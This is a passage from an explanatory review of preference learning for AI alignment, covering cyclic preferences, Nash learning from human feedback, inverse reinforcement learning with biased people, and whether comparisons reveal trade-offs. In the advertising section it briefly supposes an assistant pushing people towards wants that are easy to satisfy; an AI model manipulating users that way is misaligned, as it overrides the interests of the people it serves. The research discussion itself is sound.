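If X is at (1, 0), Y at (−0.5, 0.87) and Z at (−0.5, −0.87), the three are evenly spaced around a circle. Then s(X, Y) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The formula gives the same result for Y over Z and for Z over X, so each preference in the cycle has a probability of about 70%. Multiplying every s by 5 raises that to almost 99%. If the second number is 1 for every option, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

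Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough numbers per option, this kind of model can reproduce any skew-symmetric table. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the cycles are real, since a large enough model would also fit cycles produced by noise. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, restrict which tables the model can fit by assuming that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the table. Their model did better than Bradley–Terry in simulations and on real data.

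One can also separate the cycle from the ranking, as *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) does. For the driver whose three percentages (73%, 73% and 60%) fit no set of Bradley–Terry scores, each route's score is its average log-odds against all three routes, counting zero against itself. The differences between these scores are the ranking part, and subtracting them from the log-odds for each pair of routes leaves the cyclic part.

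| | Highway over city | City over coast | Highway over coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the choices | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ranking part | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Cyclic part | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.53 |

The driver's preferences have a sizeable cyclic part and are still transitive, because the ranking part outweighs it on the last pair.

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build this separation into a preference model. They found that the General Preference Model can fail to represent an option that beats every member of a cycle. On the plane, A beats B when B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. All the options that A beats therefore lie in one half-circle, and points in one half-circle can't form a cycle. Using a longer list of numbers for each option helps, but at any fixed length there is still at least one cycle for which the model can't represent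 an option that beats all its members. The hybrid model adds an ordinary score, which can be high enough for the best option to beat the whole cycle.

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences in cycles they constructed from ratings of responses, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 63%. Bradley–Terry could not have predicted them all, because a score can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the response labelled as better, the General Preference Model got 91.9% and Bradley–Terry 90.6% when both used a network with 8 billion parameters. The gap was wider with a 2-billion-parameter network, at 82.3% against 74.9%.

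Huang and colleagues used a newer version of the benchmark and found almost no difference at the larger size: 70.10% for Bradley–Terry, 70.08% for the General Preference Model and 70.95% for the hybrid. They emphasise the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers, 74.51% against 73.53%. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the lead appears to amount to one question. These benchmarks are also poorly suited to detecting cycles, because they mark some answers as correct and others as wrong.

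### What to choose when nothing is best

Whichever of X, Y and Z an adviser recommends, the person would rather have one of the others. Game theorists have an answer for such cases, which is to choose at random with carefully set probabilities. Imagine two players who each name an option, possibly by lottery, and let the person's preference decide the winner. The Nash solution is the lottery π that does best against its toughest rival:

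π* = the π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

Here P(π over π′) is the probability that an option drawn from π beats one drawn from π′.

Let p, q and r be the chances of drawing X, Y and Z, and count a draw against the same option as half a win. The lottery's chances of winning are then:

- against X: p/2 + r
- against Y: q/2 + p
- against Z: r/2 + q

For no rival to have the advantage, each must be at least 1/2. Since p + q + r = 1, the first condition simplifies to r ≥ q, the second to p ≥ r and the third to q ≥ p. All three hold only when p = q = r = 1/3. This lottery wins exactly half the time against X, Y, Z or any mixture of them.

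When one option beats all the others, the Nash solution picks it every time, so it agrees with any ranking that has a single best option. In an uneven cycle of three options, each option's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If the driver takes the coast road over the highway 60% of the time and keeps the two 73% preferences, the margins above 50% are 10, 23 and 23 points. The solution then picks the highway and the coast road 41% of the time each, and the city road 18%. A Bradley–Terry fit put the highway first or last for this driver depending on how often the interviewer asked about each pair. The Nash solution uses only the three percentages, so the mix of questions affects only how accurately the interviewer knows them.

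It can respond strangely to changes, though. If the driver starts taking the highway over the city road 90% of the time, the highway's share falls to 32% and the coast road's rises to 55%. The coast road gains because the city road, the option most likely to beat it, has become a weaker choice. That makes sense as strategy in a contest, but much less sense as a description of what the driver wants.

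The lottery doesn't end the person's dissatisfaction either, because if it lands on X, they would still rather have Z. The case for the lottery also assumes that people compare lotteries by averaging their pairwise preferences. The economist Peter Fishburn developed a theory of this kind in the early 1980s, generalising von Neumann and Morgenstern's to allow cycles, but a person need not accept it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) raises the practical objection that the Nash solution guards against the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic a goal for training a language model.

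### Nash learning in language models

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first using this objective to learn from human feedback, earlier in 2023. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, then developed it into a way of training language models:

1. Train a preference model that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates how likely a person is to prefer the first.
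2. Have the language model being trained write one response, and have an opponent write another. In their main version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the model as it was before this training.
3. Reward the language model according to how far the estimated probability exceeds 50%, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.
4. Update the language model and repeat.

The probability here is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the response. A cycle in such data may come from majority voting even if each person has a consistent ranking, so the method's success wouldn't show that any individual has cyclic preferences.

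Munos and colleagues tested twelve variants on summarising text, with another language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best variant to ordinary score-based training 59.8% of the time. The figure was 48.9% for a variant that played only against itself and 14.8% for one that played only against the original model. The researchers said the experiment wasn't meant to show that either approach was superior, because the two used different learned models of preference.

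Later studies made larger claims. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) used the General Preference Model to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, an approximate method that repeatedly collects new responses and trains on pairs of them. The table also includes training results from Zhang and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Length-controlled figures correct for judges' bias toward long answers. The reference answers and judges differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

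| Study and measure | Score-based method | General-preference method |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, uncorrected | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, length-controlled | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| Tsai and colleagues, length-controlled | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, Arena-Hard benchmark | 40.9% | 46.8% |
| Umer and colleagues, length-controlled | 41.9% | 56.5% |

In the first study, correcting for length turns the small gain into a loss. The other gains are substantial, but cycles probably explain little of them.

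Tsai and colleagues' result is the clearest case. GPT-4o rated each response from 0 to 6, and ratings always produce a ranking, so the training pairs for a single prompt could not contain a cycle. The eight-point advantage over direct preference optimization must have come from something else, such as fresh responses in every round or the example answers that GPT-4o supplied. GPT-4o also judged the results, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

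Umer and colleagues' advantage came mostly from using several dimensions. Their method reached 44.2% with one pair of numbers per response, which is already enough to represent a cycle, and 56.5% with three pairs. They attribute the improvement to the extra dimensions keeping the language model from pursuing one quality, such as length, at the expense of the others. The score-based run had also peaked before the point where they compared it with their method.

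Huang and colleagues changed both the preference model and the training schedule. Their schedule multiplies the cyclic part by 0, 0.29 and 0.42 in the three rounds, and the ranking part by 2, 1.71 and 1.58, so the ranking part had more weight in every round. When they kept the training method fixed and changed only the preference model, the hybrid still did better than Bradley–Terry. But they acknowledge that its cyclic part may have captured some of the ranking.

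The Nash solution can also improve answers without training. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) draw 64 responses from a language model, estimate the preference for every pair, and solve the same kind of inequalities as for X, Y and Z. On a summarising task, this raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5%, about the same as a model trained by direct preference optimization.

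They also prove that errors in the preference model can grow more when the assumption of scores is dropped. If the response one needs turns up only once in 100 samples, errors can grow by a factor on the order of 100 without scores, compared with about 10 with them. If people's preferences are in fact close to a ranking, a developer who drops the assumption risks these larger errors for very little benefit.

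### Trading in a circle

Many philosophers and economists consider cyclic preferences irrational because others can exploit people who have them. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes gave an early version of this "money-pump" argument in 1955. Suppose the person owns X and will pay a dollar to swap any option for one they prefer. A trader offers Z for X, then Y for Z, then X for Y. The person accepts every time and ends up with X again, three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

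The argument assumes that the person will pay. If the person who counts wins treated money as a fourth value, each trade would be a two–two tie, and they would have no reason to accept it. But each trade would be a tie whether the price was a cent or a million dollars, which is a serious fault in the rule.

The rule that protects a system with a partial ranking, never to accept an option worse than one already given up, also stops the money pump. Someone who starts with X accepts Z and then turns down Y, because Y is worse than X. But the option they end with depends on the one they started with. Someone who starts with Y ends with X, and someone who starts with Z ends with Y. They also have to refuse a trade they would like to make if they considered it by itself.

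Another reply is that the context changes the options, so there was never a cycle. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. But when he can choose only between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. Staying at home after turning down Rome is therefore a different option from staying at home after turning down the mountains. If the two are counted separately, Maurice has an ordinary ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, the mountains, and home instead of the mountains. The money pump may also fail, because if he starts at home and trades for the mountains and then for Rome, going home again could still feel cowardly, and he would refuse the last trade.

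This reply would make transitivity an empty requirement if it were used without limit, since relabelling the options can remove any cycle. Broome therefore treats two options as different only when the difference could justify preferring one of them. Cowardice could justify such a preference, but the person who counts wins cannot use this defence, because nothing about X changes when the alternative is Z instead of Y.

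The reply also makes Maurice's values harder to infer. Nobody can offer him a choice between staying home when he could have gone to Rome and staying home when he could have gone to the mountains, because the two belong to different sets of alternatives. An observer must either assume how he ranks them or ask him why he chose as he did.

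## The view that choices alone do not reveal values

An observer who studies Maurice's trips assumes that he chooses what he wants, whether his preferences form a circle or an ordinary ranking. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Behaviour depends on a person's goals and on how the person turns them into actions. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour, so an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot infer the goals without assuming something about how the person pursues them.

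### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's goals with a reward function, R, and how the person pursues them with a planner, p. A planner takes any reward function and returns a plan, π, for what the person would do in every situation. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour when p(R) = π.

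Suppose the driver takes the highway instead of the city road. Here are three pairs that explain the choice.

| Goal | Planner | What an assistant should choose for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Highway 1, city road 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Highway |
| Highway −1, city road 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | City road |
| Both 0 | Takes the highway whatever the goal | Either |

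All three explanations predict with certainty that the driver will take the highway. Watching the driver for longer doesn't help, because the same constructions can fit everything a person does in their life, for example by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. New kinds of trips could have determined the Shanghai drivers' weights, but no trip can distinguish between these three explanations.

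Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choices alone do not reveal values, even to an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation. They define a planner as a rule that maps reward functions to behaviour. Every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that behaviour. They also conclude from an earlier theorem that, whatever an assistant does, its loss under some goal it can't rule out is at least half the worst possible loss.

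Deliberately taking the worst road would be absurd, but competing explanations of a choice can both be sensible. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two opposite goals. She may want the money and be going by the cards, in which case she expects to win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big and be going by his confidence, in which case she expects to lose.

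This kind of ambiguity would be harmless in physics. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories with identical predictions are equally good for making predictions. But an assistant that acts on Alice's behalf needs to know her goal, and predicting her next move perfectly isn't enough to identify it.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair, and argue as follows:

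1. Anyone who has a pair can generate the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. Each pair in the table adds only a few lines to that program, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does and 0 to anything else, then take the highest". All three are close to the minimum length.
3. A pair that people would find reasonable must also record where the person goes wrong and by how much, which takes more lines.
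4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the goal gives a pair of nearly the same length with the opposite goal.

They present the claim that a reasonable pair takes more lines as a conjecture. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of participants' social security numbers changed how much the participants would pay for various goods (a bias called anchoring). A reasonable account has to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

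The minus signs are a weaker argument than they look. A common way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program, so if the two signs add ten bits, the opposite goal becomes about a thousand times less likely, which could be enough to dismiss it. But the same rule would favour the three pairs in the table over the reasonable pair by a much larger factor if, as seems likely, a full account of someone's biases takes far more than ten bits beyond the behaviour itself.

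Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. The result still holds when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex does exclude the three pairs, but one could still meet this requirement by dividing all situations into two groups and using a different pair in each.

### Facts and norms about error

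An observer could use several assumptions to decide between the pairs. Assuming that people usually do what serves their goals rules out the driver who seeks out the worst road. If the observer knows people's goal in some situations, such as escaping a burning building, the observer can learn from those situations how people go wrong. An observer can also assume a formula for errors, as Bradley and Terry did.

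Part of any such assumption is factual. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student's earlier estimates could show whether they habitually underestimate how long work will take. But calling the missed deadline a mistake also implies that the student should have started earlier by their own standards, and no record of behaviour shows that. An observer who attributes the late nights to a taste for short-term pleasure would conclude that the student enjoys them. Shah and colleagues add that nobody would want an assistant to delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

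Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar problem about advertising. Suppose a manipulative advertisement gets someone to buy a product. The advertisement may have changed what the person wants, or it may have made them act against unchanged goals. Both explanations fit the purchase. An assistant that always assumes the person's wants changed has a reason to push people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

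People also disagree about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break the rule of weighing each outcome by its probability. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Another study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. For these reasons, Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions normative and compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

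### How people read one another

People constantly infer each other's goals, and often agree. Observers could work out whether Alice wants money or Bob's love by watching how she responds to his flirting, what she tells her closest friends and what she does after glimpsing his cards. In the blog post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts this but says it works only because observers already assume that Alice is like other people. An agent could want love yet always behave like someone who wanted money, but it would not be human in the usual sense. He calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and proposes giving machines the assumptions that people already share, such as that alcohol impairs judgement.

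A commenter objected that these assumptions are just as hard to identify as the preferences themselves, since they too are inside people's heads. Armstrong agreed that the assumptions are no easier to extract, but thinks both can be extracted if one looks inside. In one version of his poker example, Alice is one of two possible computer programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. One can tell them apart by reading the code, provided the labels in it mean what they seem to mean. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say they can't do this with human brains now and won't be able to in ten years.

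Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest the more specific assumption that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. An observer can use this assumption to guess which errors to expect, and has a reason to give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. They say it may avoid the problem that defeats simplicity. It does so by stipulation, since it rules out an agent that works out the best action and then takes the worst, which would be a poor use of its resources. They are open about this, and say the assumption has normative appeal because it is a way to make sense of people as rational creatures who make mistakes.

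### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a person's errors along with their goals. They simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged risks, and half of them also acted with random noise. A neural network had to infer the rewards, and the researchers measured how much of the possible reward someone would collect by acting on its answer.

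| What the network assumed | Share of possible reward, average over all simulated people | Correct predictions of an error-free person's actions |
|---|---|---|
| People act perfectly | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| People act with Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Errors learned, with the goals known in some grids | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Errors learned, starting from near-perfect behaviour | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Errors learned, with neither aid | 2.6% | 72.4% |

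(Boltzmann noise makes better actions exponentially more likely, as in the method that inferred the Shanghai drivers' weights.) The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The network that could fit any combination of goals and errors predicted behaviour best, but its inferences about the goals were nearly worthless. A modest assumption, either that people are roughly rational or that some of their goals are known, was enough to fix this.

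The gain from learning the errors was smaller than the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact calculation. For an error-free person, the learning methods got about 86% to 89%, while the exact calculation got 98.1%. The exact calculation also got 96% to 99% for several people who gave in to temptation or misjudged risks, even though it ignored those biases, as long as their actions weren't noisy. Shah and colleagues suspect that the task was forgiving, because an observer who correctly identifies the best square can go there and stay. When the person's actions were noisy but otherwise unbiased, the exact calculation got 8.7%. All the people were simulated, and the method assumes that a person makes the same kinds of error across similar tasks.

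Errors can even help an observer infer preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals the preference, at least to an observer who knows that this person is an optimist.

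### Fixing the error model

Economists and computer scientists more often fix the planner in advance. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if people act with Boltzmann noise of a known strength, their behaviour identifies the reward function up to a term that depends only on the situation. For a trip, this is like adding five points when the driver enters a motorway and taking five away at the exit. The total stays the same, so the driver still chooses the same route.

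Even then, a reward estimate can fit behaviour perfectly and still be badly wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial estimate that sets each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Suppose a student with a deadline spends 90% of evenings writing. The estimate gives writing a reward of −0.1 and everything else −2.3, as if writing were pleasant in itself. This reproduces the student's behaviour exactly, but it still predicts writing on 90% of evenings after the deadline has passed. An experiment that removed the deadline would expose the error, and the paper suggests such changes of environment as one way to identify rewards. These experiments would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which the planner is also unknown.

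The other danger is assuming the wrong planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that an observer with a correct Boltzmann model will rank all possible courses of action as the person does. They then examine how far real behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the inferred goals go wrong, and conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors. Such errors don't always occur, since Shah and colleagues' exact calculation did well on several biased people.

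In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer reward functions without assuming a formula for people's errors. The observer only sets a limit on how far each person's result can fall short of the best possible one, and keeps every reward function under which the result is within that limit. If several people share the same goals, the observer keeps only the reward functions that fit all of them.

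The driver's two routes show how this works. In the original units, the city road scores 0.3 higher on efficiency and the highway 0.8 higher on sustainability. If the weight on efficiency is w and the weight on sustainability is 1 − w, someone who takes the city road instead of the highway loses 0.8 − 1.1w, if that number is positive. If the observer knows that this person loses at most 0.25, w must be at least 0.5. If a second person with the same values takes the highway and loses at most 0.08, w can't be more than 0.8. Together, the two different choices and the limits on loss place w between 0.5 and 0.8.

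Kim and colleagues prove that adding people to the data can only shrink the set, and that with enough variety the set can narrow towards the goals that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the data behaves optimally. But a reward function that values everything equally always fits, because nobody loses anything under it, so the researchers need further conditions to exclude it. The limits also have to be right, since one that is too tight can rule out the true goals. Each limit is measured against those goals, so whoever supplies it has already judged how well the person is doing by their own standards.

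### Someone who is still learning

These methods mostly assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. But someone new to a film service is still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences from their choices alone, without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

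The answer depends on how the person learns. Suppose first that the learner has "no regret", meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with making the best choice every time, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best option by assuming it is the learner's most recent choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's.

No method can guarantee more than that. The proof uses a learner who picks a thriller every night from the start. This person may like only thrillers or may like every genre equally, and has no regret in either case. Some learners will reveal more by trying comedies for a month and dropping them, but the no-regret assumption doesn't ensure this. The guarantee is also weaker than the word "preferences" suggests, because the observer's reward function gives 1 to the last choice and 0 to everything else,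 much like the first pair in the driver's table. In effect, the observer copies the learner.

Learners with Boltzmann noise reveal more because they keep choosing inferior options some of the time, and how often they choose each one indicates how inferior it is. Suppose a user settles into watching thrillers on 60% of evenings, comedies on 30% and documentaries on 10%. If the noise parameter is 1 and the rewards add up to zero, taking the logarithms of these frequencies and subtracting the average logarithm from each gives rewards of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if the learner keeps trying every option and its own estimates improve fast enough.

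The observer has to supply both the noise parameter and the fixed total. If the parameter were 2, the rewards inferred from the same evenings would be half as large. The researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, that similar guarantees hold for this kind of learner when predicting choice probabilities and picking the best option. They also acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture people's limited ability to work out what each option is worth.

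### Preferences as the wrong target

Another objection would hold even if an observer could infer every preference perfectly. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a preference gives only the order of two options, not the reasons for it. People construct preferences from reasons and values, so an AI system that learned only the preferences would often extend them to new options in ways the person wouldn't endorse. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also questions the assumption that aligning a machine with preferences also aligns it with values.

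Defenders of weighted sums could respond by making each value a feature and learning its weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this but think it oversimplifies. Helpfulness isn't a quantity like litres of fuel, because judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action served that purpose. They also doubt that people can always trade one value against another, and give the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom.

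"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to each system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate these standards. An assistant would then not have to discover everything its user wants, but someone would still have to infer which standards people accept from what they say and choose.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. They also found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 91% didn't say whose values they meant, and only 9% based values on principles.

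These figures probably overstate the pattern for the field as a whole. Smart and colleagues drew the sample from papers that cite four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The readers also agreed only moderately. On whether a paper defined values, pairs of readers gave the same answer 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On whether it relied on preferences or principles, they agreed 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47, so the 82% is on firmer ground than the 79%. (Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same.)

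### Asking for reasons

If reasons come before preferences, an observer could try to learn the reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the results against each other where possible, and finally acts on the resulting order, which may have gaps. An observer could try to infer the earlier stages from the person's decisions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information. They suggest also using language models for the approximate meaning of words like "helpful". Asking people would get the reasons more directly. Flanigan and Si propose having people describe their priorities before comparing cases, and Liscio and colleagues describe an agent that asks Amber why she voted as she did.

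Developers can also start from recorded choices and search for written principles that would reproduce them. For the PRISM user who preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa, the candidates include "prefer accurate answers" and "prefer longer answers". Asking the user to choose between a short correct answer and a long wrong one would distinguish the two. Users can read and dispute these principles, unlike a neural network's scores. But a principle can predict choices well without being part of anyone's values. If hurried raters pick whatever looks thorough, "prefer longer answers" will fit their choices but describe a habit they would disown. Similarly, the network that predicted best in Shah and colleagues' experiment learned almost nothing about the goals.

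Whether stated reasons are more reliable than choices depends on the possible sources of error. Alice could explain in one sentence why she played the poker hand as she did, while her calls and folds cannot reveal her reasons without further assumptions. But her explanation is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers it too. If she is losing on purpose to flatter Bob, she has a good reason not to say so.

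Honest people can also be wrong about their reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people were partly blind to their own biases and in which the order of the questions changed how they assessed their own values. If the digits of someone's social security number influenced their offer for a box of chocolates, they are unlikely to list the digits among their reasons. The offers alone don't show that this influence was a mistake, but the person would probably call it one once told about it. Armstrong expects people to be truthful when they call anchoring a bias. Stated reasons are therefore most useful for deciding which choices to discount, while choices are most useful for checking whether people act on the reasons they give. Nobody has an independent record of a person's values that would show which of the two is more accurate overall.

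## Whether comparisons can settle trade-offs without numbers

Researchers disagree about what a person's choices would reveal even if the person made no mistakes and had no hidden motives. Some think that enough comparisons would show how much each thing matters to the person. Others think that any number of comparisons would show only a ranking, and that learning the trade-offs requires another kind of data.

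Some comparisons clearly do settle trade-offs. A driver who takes the highway over the city road accepts a longer trip to save fuel. If that driver would lose a minute to save half a litre but not to save a quarter of a litre, a minute is worth somewhere between the two amounts, and further questions can narrow the range. (This assumes a constant rate of exchange, as a weighted sum does.)

Language model developers usually ask raters to compare two answers to the same prompt, so the raters don't weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another. Training makes such trade-offs anyway. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization. The model's overall fit improved, but its fit to 27% of the comparisons got worse.

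### Two developers with the same answers

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the preferred model from comparisons within single prompts. They treat a language model as a package of answers, one for each prompt, and assume that a developer can rank whole packages. The proof needs only two models and two imaginary developers, here called Rosa and Karl:

1. Model A and model B give the same answers to every prompt except two. A is better on a medical question, and B is better at polishing a letter.
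2. Rosa and Karl agree about which answer is better on each of these prompts, and on every other prompt too.
3. Rosa thinks the medical question matters more, so she prefers model A. Karl thinks the letter matters more, so he prefers model B.
4. When an interviewer asks them to compare answers one prompt at a time, they give identical replies.
5. A training method that sees only these replies must pick the same model for both, and one of them will get the wrong model.

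Asking about more prompts doesn't help, because Rosa and Karl agree about all of them. Counting wins can also favor the model with far less valuable improvements. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other makes two improvements worth 0.2 each and so wins on two prompts out of three.

The proof concerns what people compare, and it doesn't show that trade-offs require numbers. The qualitative question "Would you rather have the correct medical answer or the polished letter?" would be enough to tell Rosa from Karl. Comparing real models this way is hard in practice because they differ on a huge number of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum remark that a labeller might need weeks to decide which of two commercial models they prefer.

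### What errors can reveal

The case for ordinary comparisons relies on people being inconsistent. If their errors follow a known formula, such as Bradley–Terry, how often they choose each answer shows the gap between the two answers' scores. Rosa would then pick the better medical answer more reliably than the better letter, and Karl would do the reverse. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a comparison simply records which answer is better.

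Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an observer can learn more from people who make this kind of error than from people who always pick the better option. If people compare stretches of behaviour with Boltzmann noise of a known strength, unlimited data identify the reward for every possible step. Without noise, the same comparisons reveal only how the stretches rank.

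*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that can choose between a certain 0 and an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The program should gamble, but it should not if the prize is only 9. A rater who compares the outcomes without error ranks them the same way in both cases, so the ranking alone can't determine whether the program should gamble.

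Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise in the comparisons, and that with many other kinds of noise, comparisons don't reveal how much better one option is than another.

Whitfill and Slocum give an everyday case in which the formula fails. One answer corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and another replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone prefers each corrected version. If each wins 99% of the time, Bradley–Terry gives both corrections a gap of 4.6, as if they were equally important. The win rate measures how reliably people can tell which answer is better, but not how much they care.

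Large gaps would be hard to measure even if the formula were right. A gap of 9.2 corresponds to a 99.99% chance of winning, so only one reversal would be expected in 10,000 answers, and most real datasets contain a single answer for each pair. A reward model can make up for some of this by pooling similar pairs, but pooling spelling corrections with each other won't show that they matter less than medical corrections.

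*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) helps locate the mistake by distinguishing three orderings: which option is better, how strong each preference is, and how easy each comparison is. One utility function can represent all three only if strength and ease both follow the same utility differences. For the spelling correction, the comparison is easy but the preference is weak.

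Without any assumption about noise, choice frequencies don't even reveal which option a person prefers. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe someone choosing between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. The person's attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, and they take the certain dollar 60% of the time. On those occasions they prefer it only moderately, by at most 0.83 units of utility. On bolder occasions they prefer the lottery by as much as 2.31 units, and its average utility comes out 0.05 higher. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the dollar. (The example counts average utility as the true preference and sets the utility of the dollar to 1 on every occasion, which one could dispute.)

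### When attention varies between questions

Raters also put more effort into some questions than others, and some differences take more effort to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by adding two terms to the usual formula:

log-odds of a choice = default + attention × difference in value

The difference in value is the one the rater would find after considering everything relevant. Attention is how much of that difference affects the rater's choice. The default covers habits such as favouring the first option or the longer one. An even split of votes can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better and raters didn't notice. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden".

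Attention only rescales the scores if it is the same for every question and there are no defaults, but it can change the ranking if it varies between questions. The table uses Xing's example of three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. C might contain a flaw that is obvious beside B but hard to spot beside A.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Raters who pick the better answer |
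|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. Suppose each pair gets 100 votes. A wins 60 + 60 = 120 votes and B wins 40 + 88 = 128. When every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks the options by total wins. The fitted scores are about 1.11 for B and 0.98 for A, with C at 0.

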